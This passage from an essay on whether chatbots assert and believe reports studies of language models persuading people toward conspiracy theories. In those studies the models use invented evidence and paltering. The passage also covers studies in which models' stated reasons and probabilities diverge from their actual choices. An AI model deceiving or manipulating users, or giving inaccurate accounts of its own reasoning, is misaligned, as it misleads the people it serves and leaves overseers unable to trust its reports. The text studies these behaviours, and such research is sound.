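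The objection seems stronger for names than for ambiguous words, which may not be much of a problem because a chatbot's answer usually makes clear what it is about. If a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and writes that a bat can, readers will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the reader supplies this meaning, which they call *ersatz meaning*, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer. They allow that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge this way. So even on their view, we can ask whether a chatbot's sentences, read in the usual way, tend to be true, and whether its makers designed it so that they would be.

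### Arguing for whatever the prompt asks

The purpose of a chatbot's assertions can also depend on its instructions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The prompts allowed the model to lie, except in one experiment, where the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Afterwards, the researchers told people if the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims.

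These are the results when the model's task was to argue for the theory:

| Model | Average change in belief | Share of the model's claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
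| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When GPT-4o argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points without safeguards, 12.9 with them and 11.0 when it was instructed to be accurate. So without that instruction GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one, though debunking produced more of the very large changes. One person's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

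The instruction to be accurate worked partly by making GPT-4o abandon its task of arguing for the theory. It did so in 14.8% of those conversations, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In these cases, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%, even without an instruction to be accurate.

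GPT-4o must have had some way of telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, or the instruction could not have made its claims more accurate. Another AI system with web access rated the claims, so "accurate" here means roughly "supported by online sources". Without the instruction, GPT-4o mixed true and false claims according to what would persuade, which is very close to what Frankfurt described. Indifference to truth may therefore depend on the instruction a model is given rather than being a trait of the model itself, much as a model's endorsement of the aether depended on its playing Darwin. An important difference is that these people, unlike an actor's audience, didn't know that the model had permission to lie.

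A speaker can also obey the truth norm in every sentence and still mislead. When the accurate GPT-4o did argue for a theory, its effect on belief was 64% as large as the standard model's. The standard model was allowed to lie, but the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, which means choosing true facts and omitting their context so that people draw a false conclusion. Rewarding accurate sentences wouldn't prevent this unless the reward also depended on what the whole answer suggested.

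### When words and choices come apart

In two other studies, nobody told the models to mislead anyone, so the researchers could compare what the models said with what they chose. Smolin and Wilder wrote questions that ask for the same decision in different words. Suppose a bet earns two points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. As with the penalties for wrong answers, the payoffs set a threshold, and someone who wants as many points as possible should accept whenever she thinks the event is more than 33.3% likely. The same threshold applies if an instruction tells her to act above a probability of 33.3%, or if missing the event is penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm. A model that says an event is 60% likely but turns down the bet has made a choice that doesn't fit the probability it stated.

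The most capable models were largely consistent across these versions. The weaker ones often needed a higher probability before they would act when the question was about a bet. Their stated probabilities may still have been sincere, since people who dislike risk also turn down good bets. For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of what the researchers could predict from all the other answers together.

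Freedman and Toni looked at the reasons models give. They asked eight versions of small models to choose between two options, for example two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. The model also had to name the feature that mattered most. From 400 such problems in each subject, the researchers estimated a weight β for each feature and fitted:

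logit P(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β × (A's level − B's level)

Levels run from −1 (low) to 1 (high). Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for durability, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, while B is one level better on safety and two on durability, the sum is 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the model should choose B about 62% of the time. Safety contributes the most in B's favor. If the model says that durability was decisive, its stated reason doesn't match the one inferred from its choices.

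On 100 new problems in each subject, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time, but the feature a model named matched the formula's feature only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches were close calls, like the one between safety and durability. The named feature differed from the formula's in 11% of cases when one feature was clearly ahead, and in 42% when the top two were nearly tied. In 314 cases of disagreement, the researchers removed the information about one of the features to see which was right. Removing the formula's feature changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

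So a model's choices were better evidence of what moved it than its own account was. That account is a claim about the model itself, however, and a model can be wrong about why it chose a drug while being right about how safe the drug is. A conflict over the facts would be more serious. Suppose a chatbot says that a mushroom is 95% likely to be safe, but leaves it out of every recipe. This isn't really a conflict, because a 5% chance of poisoning is a good reason to leave it out. But if the chatbot also bets at even odds that the mushroom is poisonous, caution can't explain the choice, and there are several things we could say about its belief:

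- **The belief goes with the choice.** Someone who assures us that the ice is safe and then walks round the pond probably doesn't believe it. The chatbot's reassurance may just be the kind of sentence that raters liked.
- **The belief goes with the assertion.** Hume's man in the cage says truthfully that the cage is secure, although he clings to the bars. Some habit from training may have produced the chatbot's bet, as imagination moves the man's hands.
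- **There is no belief about the mushroom.** If small changes of wording reverse both the assertion and the bet, an interpretationist has no stable opinion to attribute to the chatbot.

One way to decide is to give the chatbot a botanist's report and see whether its assertions or its choices change, and whether the change carries over to other tasks. The states behind the assertion and the choice may also both have the function of being true, with one of them wrong.

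A model's answers can also vary with the reasoning that precedes them. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So a chatbot that says one thing in one conversation and chooses as though it were false in another may not be insincere in either, because its reasoning may have led to a different opinion each time.
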